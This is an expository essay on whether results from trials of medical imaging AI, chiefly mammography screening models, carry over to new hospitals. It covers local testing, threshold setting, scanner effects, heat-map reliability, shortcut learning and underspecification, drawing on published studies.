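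The number of sites matters even more for estimating $\tau$, which largely determines the width of the prediction interval. Suppose investigators measured the effect at every site perfectly and found a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% confidence interval for $\tau$ would run from 2.8 to 18.6 points with four sites, and from 4.0 to 6.7 with 30. Four sites are also too few to explain why the effect differs between sites, since skill, patients and equipment could each account for the differences equally well.

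MASAI had four sites and England's EDITH trial will have 30, so EDITH could show much more about variation between hospitals. To make this possible, its investigators would need to publish each site's results, along with how many cancers the site's radiologists found before they had AI.

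## Testing the model and setting its threshold at the new hospital

A local test measures the model's errors on the hospital's own stored images. To predict how the model will affect patients, the hospital has to combine those measurements with the results of a trial in which clinicians acted on the model's flags and researchers followed the patients.

### Joining a local test to a trial

Agencies that assess medical tests have long combined evidence in a similar way. Since 2005, the committee that advises Australia's government on funding medical services has recommended a "linked evidence approach" for tests that lack an adequate trial of their own. Assessors combine studies of the test's accuracy, studies of how its results change doctors' decisions, and trials of the treatments that follow. Merlin, Lehman and colleagues (2013), in *The "linked evidence approach" to assess medical tests*,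 found that 96% of 89 Australian evaluations used this approach or a shortened version of it.

The approach relies on the transferability assumption, which is that the patients the new test identifies are essentially the same as those in the treatment trials. This assumption can fail when a more accurate test finds extra cases of a different kind, because no trial has treated such patients. A third of the 15 evaluations of highly accurate tests reported difficulties with the approach.

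Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, give two conditions for assuming that a treatment will also benefit the extra cases a new test finds and older tests miss. These patients' risk without treatment must be high enough to justify treating them, and the treatment must reduce that risk by the same proportion as in the cases that older tests found. Their example is MRI for women with breast cancer, which reveals tumours that other imaging misses. Surgeons often operate more extensively as a result, but it was unclear whether this improved the women's health.

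A hospital that wants to use a trial like MASAI has fewer steps to connect, because the trial already covered every step from the image to the interval cancers. It only needs to replace the trial's error rates with its own. This is valid if patients with the same kind of disease and the same flag would have the same expected outcomes at the hospital as in the trial.

This assumption can fail even when the overall sensitivity matches. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 90% in both the trial and the hospital. In the trial, 8 of every 10 extra cancers it found were invasive, but at the hospital only 4 of every 10 are, and the rest are early growths that might never have caused harm. The hospital will find as many extra cancers as the trial did but may gain only about half the benefit. The hospital can check for this by comparing the size and grade of the cancers in its local test with those in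 the trial.

### One validation for every hospital

Researchers disagree about how much a hospital can rely on tests done elsewhere. External validation means testing a model on patients from a different place or time than those used to develop it, and many medical journals require it. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (2020), Futoma, Simons and colleagues say they think the emphasis on external validation is misplaced. They imagine a large hospital that builds a model to identify patients at high risk of a contagious bowel infection. The model helps prevent outbreaks there but fails at a rural partner hospital, which lacks the first hospital's programme for controlling antibiotic use. The failure gives the first hospital no reason to stop using the model. They also argue that developers who aim for a model that works everywhere often end up with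 one that is mediocre in many places.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that every hospital test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards. The hospital would first test the model on past data, then run it in "silent mode", recording its output for current patients without letting it affect their care. They argue that researchers usually choose external datasets because they are available, so good results on a few of them are weak evidence of how the model will perform at the next hospital. They would question how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much care differs between those cities.

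*All models are local* (2023), a longer version of their argument, considers a hospital with no data of its own whose patients resemble those in an earlier validation. They would still want a pilot phase, because nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and hospitals with similar patients can have different equipment and routines.

These arguments are strongest for models that use records of care, such as which tests a doctor ordered. Futoma and colleagues accept that some imaging models, such as those for diabetic eye disease, may work across many places. Imaging models still need local tests, because a mammogram depends on the hospital's machines and software, even though it contains no information about the hospital's antibiotic policy.

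Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no model is ever fully validated, but they still defend external validation. They recommend testing a model at many sites as well as locally, because a single local test cannot show how much performance varies between sites. They cite a model for predicting deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87 for a new group. The number of deaths was on average 0.65 times the number predicted, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. From these results, a hospital could learn before collecting any data that the model would probably rank its patients fairly well, but that the predicted probabilities might be badly wrong.

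Results from other sites can also make a small local test more informative. Suppose a model's true sensitivity averages 88% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and a new hospital measures 82%, with a standard error of 4 points. The two figures are equally uncertain, so the best estimate of the model's sensitivity at the new hospital is halfway between them, at 85%, and the standard error falls to 2.8 points. This calculation would be wrong for a hospital with an unusual scanner.

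Such evidence is scarce. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) found that fewer than 4% of the studies in leading medical informatics journals over 13 years had tested their systems on data from a different setting. A single external test can also mislead, according to *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, because the result may depend heavily on which dataset the researchers chose. Even with plenty of evidence from elsewhere, a hospital would need its own data to set a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues note that predicted probabilities usually vary more between places than discrimination does, and the scanner studies found the same pattern for thresholds.

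### Google's model in the NHS

A large English study shows how much a threshold can depend on when and where the data were collected. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography model on past images of 115,973 women aged 50 to 70 who had attended five NHS screening services, mostly in 2015 and 2016. The researchers set a threshold for each service using data from other women. They counted every cancer found within 39 months of the screen.

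| | Google's model | First radiologist or other reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Share of women recalled | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

Both sensitivities look low because the total includes cancers that appeared between screens or at the next one, three years later. Some of these may not have been visible on the earlier images. For cancers that the original screening had found, the model's sensitivity was 91.3%.

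The AI did well at all five services and on all three makes of machine, but its recall rate differed between two Hologic models. It would have recalled 6.3% of 77,840 women on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of 4,692 women on the newer Selenia Dimensions. The newer machine supplied only 4% of the images, so it had little influence on the overall results.

In the winter of 2023–24, the researchers ran the model at two of the five services, which screened women at 12 sites in London, without showing the radiologists its output. The model processed 9,266 examinations, starting with thresholds based on the images from around 2016. After about two weeks, the researchers compared its recall rates with those of the first readers and raised both thresholds.

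| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's recall rate, thresholds from 2016 data | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's recall rate in the same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Model's recall rate, new thresholds | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader's recall rate in the same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the model to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader did. Service 1 just met this target, but at Service 2 the gap was still 5.3 points after one adjustment.

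The AUC was 0.98 in both stages of the study when the researchers counted cancers the same way. This suggests that the scores had shifted while discrimination stayed about the same, as seems to have happened in Grampian. But the second stage included only 73 cancers, so the AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.02 either way, and the study could have missed a small loss of discrimination.

Kelly and colleagues blame several changes since 2016. The services had bought newer machines, the human readers had become less likely to recall healthy women, and the mix of patients differed. The study cannot show how much each change contributed. Recall rates also varied considerably from week to week, so part of the fall after the adjustment may reflect differences between the women screened before and after.

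### Setting thresholds on the wrong patients

*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) created mismatches like these on purpose. It comes from the team behind VAI.B, a Swedish platform for testing breast imaging AI. The study used images taken in three Swedish regions between 2008 and 2019, from 7,790 examinations of women who received a breast cancer diagnosis within three years and 38,509 of women who did not. It ran three commercial systems on all of them: Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and Therapixel's MammoScreen. The systems are labelled AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3 in the results.

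For each system, the researchers first found the threshold at which it would detect as many cancers as two radiologists had. They then set the threshold again using a deliberately unrepresentative selection of examinations, such as only women in their forties, and applied it to the full, representative data. The table shows how much the results differed from those at the first threshold. The changes are relative, so +100% means twice as many, and each range covers the three systems.

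| Examinations used to set the threshold | Cancers detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 40–49 only | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Women aged 50–69 only | +6% to +7% | +26% to +37% |
| Women aged 70–74 only | −2% to −9% | −11% to −26% |
| Cancers in women up to 55, healthy women over 55 | +16% to +27% | +95% to +160% |
| Cancers in women over 55, healthy women up to 55 | −0.2% to +4% | −0.2% to +19% |
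| The two lowest density categories only | +1% to +7% | +4% to +36% |
| The two highest density categories only | +8% to +16% | +44% to +80% |
| All except the highest density category | +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% |
| Recent cancers, healthy women from early years | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |
| Early cancers, healthy women from recent years | −3% to +1% | −13% to +6% |

A real programme could make a mistake like the one in the second row. Britain screens women aged 50 to 70, and Sweden screens women aged 40 to 74. A Swedish programme that adopted a threshold set on women of British screening age would detect slightly more cancers but have about a third more false alarms.

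Density had a less obvious effect. Leaving out only the densest category barely changed the AUC, because few women were in that category, but still raised false positives by about a third. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the problem. Setting the threshold on either half of the density scale raised detection in the full data, so higher scores in one half cannot fully explain the effect. Radiologists' detection rates also differ between density groups, which may have changed the target the threshold had to meet.

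The choice of cancers seems to have mattered more than the choice of healthy women. This makes sense because a threshold chosen to reach a certain detection rate depends mainly on the cancers' scores. Schurz and colleagues attribute the effect of the examination year mainly to changes in machines and their software.

Changing the make of machine caused the largest errors. When the researchers set thresholds on GE images and used them on Philips images, detection rose by 11–33% and false positives by 63–442%. In the opposite direction, detection fell by 13–33% and false positives by 39–78%. AI-2 had the smallest errors in both directions, so a change of machine affects some products much less than others.

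Suppose that AI-1, with the right threshold for each make of scanner, detects 6 cancers and raises 30 false alarms per 1,000 women. If the clinic used the GE threshold on Philips images, AI-1 would detect 8 cancers but raise 163 false alarms, and the clinic would notice within days. If it used the Philips threshold on GE images, AI-1 would detect 4.2 cancers and raise 6.5 false alarms. The drop in false alarms could look like an improvement until the missed cancers began to cause symptoms.

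In Sweden, all three systems discriminated better on Philips images than on GE images. The two makes served different regions, so other local differences may have contributed, although the women's ages and breast density were similar. In the Swiss programme, however, ProFound AI gave unusually low scores on Philips machines and missed more cancers there. A hospital should therefore not assume that a machine that suits one AI product will suit another.

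### What a hospital can learn in weeks

Recall rates are quick to check because every examination contributes to the estimate. A service that screens 30,000 women a year sees about 1,150 women in two weeks. If the model flags 11% of them, the margin of error is less than 2 percentage points. But only about 9 of these women will have a cancer that screening can find. If the model flags 8 of the 9, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 52% to nearly 100%.

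A hospital that sets its threshold by recall rate alone can therefore miss many cancers without noticing. In the earlier example with bell-curve scores, the old threshold was 1.28. Suppose 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, and a new machine raises either every score by 1 or only the healthy women's scores by 1. In both cases, the hospital responds by raising the threshold to 2.28.

| | Flags per 1,000, old threshold | Flags per 1,000, new threshold | Sensitivity, new threshold |
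|---|---|---|---|
| All scores rise | 395 | 107 | 89% |
| Only healthy women's scores rise | 394 | 104 | 59% |

The recall rates are almost identical before and after the change, but in the second case the model now misses four cancers in ten. To tell the two cases apart, the hospital needs the model's scores for women with confirmed cancer. Biopsies confirm some cancers within weeks or months, but only those that screening found.

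Cancers that everyone missed take years to appear. Of the 2,001 cancers in the first stage of the Google study, 1,125 (56%) were found only after the screening round. When Schurz and colleagues counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the examination, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93%. It fell to 73% with 24 months of follow-up, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48, although the radiologists' decisions were the same. With a short follow-up, the radiologists themselves found most of the known cancers, which makes them look better than the AI. A hospital that tried to match 93% would have to set the AI's threshold very low and accept many false alarms.

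The hospital does not yet know which women in its newest images have a missed cancer. Its older images have known outcomes but may come from machines it has since replaced or upgraded. Google's thresholds came from old images and were out of date by 2023. Schurz and colleagues could not use examinations after April 2019 because they needed three years of follow-up.

A hospital can check discrimination on images from its old machines and adjust the threshold on images from its new ones. This works if the new machines have shifted the scores without changing their order. After a few months, the hospital can partly check that by using the cancers its radiologists have found on the new machines.

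### How many cancers a local test needs

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on the number of cancers in the test. If screening finds cancer in 8 of every 1,000 women, a test with 100 cancers needs the records of about 12,500 women. The table shows the 95% confidence interval when the model flags 90% of the cancers.

| Cancers | Women screened | Confidence interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
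| 20 | 2,500 | 68–99% |
| 50 | 6,250 | 78–97% |
| 100 | 12,500 | 82–95% |
| 200 | 25,000 | 85–94% |
| 400 | 50,000 | 87–93% |

Data from the same 12,500 women would estimate the specificity to within about half a percentage point. A service that screens 30,000 women a year collects 100 cancers in five months, but a small service may need several years. If a hospital has three types of machine and wants this precision for each, it needs about 37,500 women.

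Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of the disease. Kelly and colleagues estimate that 150 to 200 cancers found by screening are enough to keep the margin within 5 points for each group of women. They equate this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at 8 cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many cancers would take about 19,000 to 25,000.

A hospital does not have to run the model on all of these images. It can take every known cancer and a random sample of the healthy women, then give the healthy women more weight to restore the true proportions. Schurz and colleagues checked this shortcut on the examinations from 2017. A sample of 5,201 examinations gave nearly the same accuracy figures for the radiologists as the full set of roughly 40,900, because it contained the same 867 cancers. The shortcut saves storage and computing, but the hospital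 must still have screened enough women to find the cancers.

Official rules and guidance do not settle how much testing a hospital should do. Health Education England's *4.3 Local validation* says only that it "may be needed" to confirm that published results hold locally. The NHS Breast Screening Programme requires two human readers, according to Kelly and colleagues, so a good local test result would not by itself allow a service to replace one of them with AI. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that reflect the intended setting, as far as the system's purpose requires. Kelly and colleagues also mention predetermined change control plans, in which a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration approves a manufacturer's changes in advance. Such a plan could cover new thresholds for individual hospitals.

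### Whether the local test makes the trial redundant

A hospital that has measured the model's errors on its own patients may know enough to predict the benefit without the trial, and so may seem to have fallen into the extrapolator's circle. Kelly and colleagues came close to making such a prediction. Without needing a randomized trial, they used past images from the five services to simulate replacing the second human reader with the model. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32%. At services where a panel reviews every proposed recall, the number of cancers sent on for review or further tests rose from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women.

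The argument against relying on such a simulation is that it stops before the most uncertain steps. The panels would have had 60% more readings to do, and the simulation does not show how many of the model's correct flags they would have dismissed. In MASAI, radiologists recalled fewer than two in five of the women with extra-high scores. Nor can a simulation show whether acting on the flags would reduce interval cancers. A trial provides evidence on both points. The local test, like the test on local mosquitoes in Khosrowi's bed-net example, checks only one step in the causal chain.

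Whether a local test is enough depends on what the hospital wants to know. Khosrowi distinguishes between whether a treatment will have any effect in a new place, whether the effect will be similar, and how large it will be. A local test can show almost by itself whether the model flags cancers that the hospital's radiologists missed. The hospital needs both the local test and the trial to predict how many fewer interval cancers there will be.

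Youssef and colleagues expect repeated local tests to also measure clinical usefulness. Silent mode cannot measure it, because clinicians do not act on the model's output. Once the model is in use, the hospital can compare its results with those from earlier years, but other changes over the same period could explain any difference. Randomly assigning patients to care with or without the model could avoid this problem. That would be a new trial, and a large enough one would make the original trial unnecessary for that hospital.

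## Ways of finding out what a model's output depends on

A local test does not explain a model's errors. People who want to understand a model better may be after any of three kinds of knowledge:

- Input features: what in the image drives the score.
- Setting characteristics: the differences between hospitals that change the score, such as the scanner, its software version or the way radiographers position the breast.
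- The error profile: how often the model errs on each kind of patient and each scanner.

Each is possible without the others. Suppose a very simple model calculates

$$\text{score}=2\times\text{edge sharpness}+\text{noise}.$$

An engineer who has this formula knows the input features, but she cannot tell from it whether a new scanner makes sharper or noisier images, or how many cancers have sharp edges. A physicist without the formula images the same test object on the old and new scanners. The score rises by 5, so he knows that the scanner matters, but not whether edges or noise caused the rise, or how many more healthy women the model will flag. An analyst runs the model on the new scanner's images of 12,500 women with known outcomes and calculates its sensitivity and specificity for each age group, but she does not know what the score responds to or whether another scanner would change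 it.

In Grampian, the image headers showed that a software upgrade had raised the recall rate, although nobody had identified the features responsible.

### Comparing hospitals

The simplest method is to run the model on images from several hospitals and compare the results. If the hospitals know which patients had the disease, this gives the model's error profile at each hospital. The comparison is weaker evidence about which characteristics of a setting matter, because hospitals differ in many ways at once. Each site in the Swiss screening programme used only one machine at a time, so women imaged on Philips machines mostly went to different sites from women imaged on other machines. Blum and colleagues could adjust only for the differences they had recorded.

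Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, investigated why results differed. They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept images from Indiana University's hospitals for testing. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

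A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each hospital: 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined figure was higher because it also rewarded the network for ranking Mount Sinai images above NIH images. Someone who ignored the images and flagged every Mount Sinai patient would flag about 91.5% of the pneumonia cases and 20.1% of the other patients, which gives an AUC of

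$$\frac{1+0.915-0.201}{2}=0.86.$$

A separate network could recognize the hospital in 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that radiographers place beside the patient to mark left and right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most individual regions of an NIH image. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department without error. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the two departments used different makes of machine, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

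Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia networks used such clues by building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
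| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The AUC on new images from the two hospitals rose as the imbalance in pneumonia between them grew, whichever hospital had more. The networks must therefore have learned which hospital's images to score higher. The fall in AUC on the Indiana images is less certain, because they included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

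This experiment provides unusually good evidence about input features, but it requires control over the training data, so a hospital that buys a finished product cannot repeat it.

### The same patient or object on two machines

Comparing images of the same patient from different scanners separates the scanner's effect from differences between patients. This is easiest in pathology, where a laboratory can scan the same slide repeatedly. *SCORPION* (2025) is a public dataset of 480 tissue regions, each scanned on five scanners.

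Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners. They used five foundation models, large networks that other developers adapt to particular tasks, to predict from the tissue's appearance whether each tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of its scores across the scanners by the size of their average. This ratio averaged 0.32 to 0.45, depending on the model. It averaged only 0.12 to 0.17 for the same models when they scanned the slides on one device at two magnifications, so ordinary variation between scans probably explains only part of the difference between scanners.

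The ratio measures how much the scanner changes the score, but it is not an error rate. A change from 3 to 4 doesn't alter the decision if the threshold is 2, and the ratio becomes very large when a specimen's average score is close to zero. Carloni and colleagues also tried an extra training step that makes the network represent scans of the same specimen more similarly. It reduced the variation between scanners by 8% to 69%, and the AUC rose slightly for all five models.

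Repeating a mammogram exposes a woman to more radiation, so breast imaging researchers mostly use test objects. Even these need many repeated images. At normal clinical settings, the repeated scores in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* had a standard deviation of 9 points. If a hospital took five images on each of two machines with that much variation, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of

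$$9\sqrt{\tfrac15+\tfrac15}=5.7\text{ points},$$

and the hospital could easily miss a true difference of 10 points. With 25 images on each machine, the standard error would be 2.5 points. A hospital could then be fairly sure whether the machine changes the score, but one artificial lesion cannot reveal how many real cancers the model would miss.

### Altering the images

Researchers can also alter existing images with software. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025) reports a study that Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center presented at a European radiology congress. Her team used 80 mammograms, 40 showing cancer, 20 showing a benign finding and 20 normal. They simulated blurring, random noise, noise with a spatial pattern, too much contrast and too little. Each problem appeared at two levels, one just acceptable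 to radiologists and one realistic but unacceptable. Two commercial AI systems and 13 breast radiologists from five countries then assessed the images.

| | Radiologists | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, original images | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| AUC, acceptable quality | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| AUC, unacceptable quality | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Same recall decision as before, acceptable quality | 83% | 75% | 80% |
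| Same recall decision as before, unacceptable quality | 82% | 68% | 78% |

The patients were the same throughout, so differences between patients cannot explain the falling AUCs. Both systems lost discrimination even on images that radiologists would have accepted, so an image that a radiologist approves may not be good enough for the AI. Although System B depended heavily on image quality, it was still more accurate on the worst images than the radiologists were on the best ones.

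For recall decisions, only System A showed a statistically significant difference from the radiologists, and only on the unacceptable images. With 80 mammograms, the study could have missed smaller differences. The published figures combine the five problems, so they do not show whether noise, blurring or contrast did the most harm. A hospital with a noisy scanner would need separate results for noise.

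Researchers can simulate a scanner's effects only as accurately as they understand what the scanner does. This is a serious limitation in mammography, because manufacturers keep their processing software secret.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the score. Grad-CAM, a common method, works in three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the values in one of its inner layers, which form a set of coarse grids covering the image.
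2. Calculate how strongly the score would respond to a small increase in each grid's values.
3. Add up the grids, giving more weight to those with a stronger response, and lay the result over the image.

At best, a heat map shows where in an image the features a model depends on are located. A bright patch over a tumour does not reveal whether the model responded to the tumour's outline, brightness or texture. A scanner's noise pattern covers the whole image, so a heat map has no particular location to highlight.

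Many heat maps may not reliably show even the location. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a simple test that compares a trained network's heat map with the one it produces after its weights are replaced with random numbers. The randomized network has learned nothing, so the two maps should differ. Guided backpropagation, one method for making heat maps, produced two virtually indistinguishable maps for an X-ray from a competition on estimating children's bone age.

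Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied a version of this test to eight heat-map methods on chest X-rays. They randomized the network one layer at a time, starting from the top. A method passed if its final map was less similar to its original map than two different patients' maps usually are to each other. Five of the eight methods failed on X-rays for collapsed lungs, and two failed on X-rays for pneumonia. XRAI, the method that located disease best, failed on both. The researchers also averaged the boxes that marked pneumonia in other patients and used the result as the map for every patient, regardless of the patient's own X-ray. This fixed map located pneumonia better than seven of the eight methods.

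Guided backpropagation passed the randomization test in Arun and colleagues' study. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation also passed there when each image contained two objects and separate networks learned to recognize one or the other. Passing is also weak evidence that a heat map is correct, because a map can change with the network's weights and still mark the wrong region.

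Hiding the highlighted regions is a more direct test. If those regions drove the score, hiding them should change it more than hiding other regions would. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven heat-map methods on a breast MRI model this way. They hid the regions in order of importance, 5% at a time, and averaged the model's confidence across the steps, with a lower average indicating a better map.

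| Order in which regions were hidden | Regions left out of the network's calculations | Regions painted black |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Four other maps | 0.41–0.45 | 0.35–0.36 |

When the researchers left regions out of the calculations, two methods did clearly better than the rest. When they painted the regions black, hardly any method did better than a random order, probably because the black patches disrupted the model. Most of the maps highlighted the tumour in an example that Poolpol and colleagues show, so their appearance gave little indication of how much they differed. The MRI model was right only 57% of the time, and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

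Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, studied models that answer written questions about chest X-rays. They hid small squares of each image in turn, recorded how much the answer changed, and compared these changes with the heat map. For three versions of Google's MedGemma and for a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL, the correlation was slightly negative (between −0.05 and −0.17), so the highlighted squares tended to affect the answer slightly less than the others. A fifth model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it barely used the image, giving the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received only the question.

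The same study also tested two ordinary networks trained to classify chest X-rays, and their heat maps matched radiologists' outlines of the disease far better than chance. The poor results therefore do not hold for every heat map. For one of these networks, though, the heat map's brightest point was inside the outline in only 37.5% of the images.

A heat map that works at one hospital could also mislead at another. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested CheXagent, a specialist chest X-ray model, by hiding either the area a radiologist had marked or a random area of the same size. In the VinDr-CXR dataset, hiding the marked area had a much larger effect than hiding a random one. In the PadChest dataset, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The model may have relied on different features in the two datasets, or the radiologists may have marked the areas differently.

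Unlike most heat maps, hiding parts of the image requires no access to the model's inner workings, so any hospital that can submit altered images and read the scores can use this method.

### Reading the scanner from inside the model

A network turns an image into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before it calculates a score. Researchers can check whether that list contains information about the scanner:

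1. Run images from several scanners or hospitals through the finished model and save the internal numbers.
2. Train a second, simple model to predict the scanner or hospital from these numbers.
3. Test the second model on images that it has not seen.

An accurate prediction doesn't by itself show that the network learned the information during training. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, used this method on brain MRI scans from six centres, with a scale on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second model scored 0.95 when it predicted the centre from the deepest layer of a network trained on about 41,000 other brain scans. It scored 0.96 with an untrained copy of the network that had random weights, and 0.95 without a network, using only the scans shrunk to a block of 12 × 12 × 12 values. The scans already contained the information about the centre, and the network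 preserved it.

Information in the internal representation may also have no influence on the score. Suppose that one internal number, $h_1$, measures the sharpness of a lesion's edge and another, $h_2$, measures noise, and that the model calculates

$$s=w_1h_1+w_2h_2.$$

If a new scanner raises $h_1$ by $a$ and $h_2$ by $b$ for the same patient, the score changes by

$$w_1a+w_2b.$$

The second model can identify the scanner whenever $a$ or $b$ is large, whatever the weights are. If the scanner changes only the noise and $w_2$ is zero, the second model identifies the scanner easily, but the score stays the same. Conversely, if $h_1$ varies a lot between patients, a small rise in everyone's $h_1$ may be too slight to identify the scanner from one image but still push many patients over the threshold.

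UNI, one of the five foundation models in Carloni and colleagues' study, illustrates the second problem. The slides did not group by scanner in a two-dimensional plot of UNI's internal numbers, although they did for the other four models. UNI's predictions still varied between scanners about as much as the other models' predictions.

The same question arises when a network's internal numbers reveal a patient's race or sex. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it remained unclear how to tell whether a model uses such information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, also distinguish whether a model encodes patient characteristics from whether it uses them.

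One way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to remove that information and see what changes. Rahbar removed the parts of the internal representation that revealed which centre the data came from. A classifier that predicted a single label performed no worse afterwards, but a network that outlined brain structures performed worse. The outlining network evidently relied on something in those parts, though it may have been anatomical detail mixed in with the information about the centre.

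*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes another approach, which measures how strongly different models encode a characteristic such as age and how unequally they perform across groups. If models that encode the characteristic more strongly also perform more unequally, they are probably using it. The method could be adapted to scanners, but it needs several versions of a model that encode the scanner to different degrees, which usually only the developer can make.

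### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Even a thorough test by the developer may leave open which features a model relies on. Suppose that in all the training images, a tumour's edge sharpness $x_1$ and its brightness $x_2$ always have the same value. The model's score is

$$s=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2.$$

Every choice of $w$ gives the same scores on these images and on any new images of the same kind, so a larger test set from the old scanners would not help the developer tell these models apart. If a new scanner then raises $x_2$ by 10 and leaves $x_1$ alone, the score rises by $10(1-w)$, which is 0 if $w=1$ and 10 if $w=0$.

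*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which is data of the same kind as the training data but not used in training. Details such as the random numbers that set the network's initial weights can affect which model it returns.

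Researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs were very similar on the standard test set. The AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the small number of images did not seem to explain all of the extra variation. In a detailed comparison of two of the networks, the calibration of their predicted probabilities was almost the same on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

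In a similar experiment, ten skin-disease networks differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. The extra variation was unlikely to be due to chance for one of the darker types, although D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

Underspecification differs from the problem in the pneumonia study. In that study, recognizing the hospital improved the networks' results on held-out images, so any network trained to do as well as possible on such images would tend to learn to recognize it. Balancing the pneumonia cases between the hospitals removed that advantage. With the retinal networks, the held-out images gave no basis for choosing one network over another, and only images from a new camera showed how they differed.

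D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the conditions in which people will use the model. These tests can compare results between groups of patients, use images from new equipment, or alter a single image and check whether the output changes as it should. Each newly trained version needs its own tests, because even if a supplier retrains a model on the same data and reports the same AUC, the new version might respond differently to a hospital's scanner.

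Underspecification also makes the evidence on heat maps harder to interpret. When Arun and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on the same chest X-rays, most heat-map methods produced quite different maps for the two networks. The maps may have been unreliable, or the networks may have relied on different parts of the image.

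## Whether justified transport requires knowing the model's input features

Researchers have few dependable ways of finding out which input features a finished model relies on. If a hospital had to know them before applying a trial result to its own patients, almost no hospital could do so today. The argument for requiring this knowledge starts from Cartwright's view that a trial result supports a prediction only in combination with other true premises:

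1. A hospital is justified in transporting a trial result only if it has reason to think that whatever produced the effect in the trial setting is also present in its own.
2. For an AI tool, what produced the effect includes the input features that the model relied on.
3. A successful trial does not reveal those features.
4. Therefore, a trial alone does not justify transport to a setting where those features may differ.

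A hospital could accept all of this and then add a local test to the trial, without ever learning the features. To require the features themselves, the argument needs another premise:

5. Only knowledge of the features can supply the reason that the trial leaves out.
6. Therefore, transport to such a setting is justified only if the hospital knows the features.

### Two models that behave identically in the trial

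In a thought experiment, the image-processing software at the trial hospital leaves a faint bright rim, or halo, around every tumour large enough to see and around some harmless lumps that look like tumours. One model, the tumour model, responds to the lumps themselves, while another, the artefact model, responds only to the halos. The two models give identical outputs for every patient in the trial.

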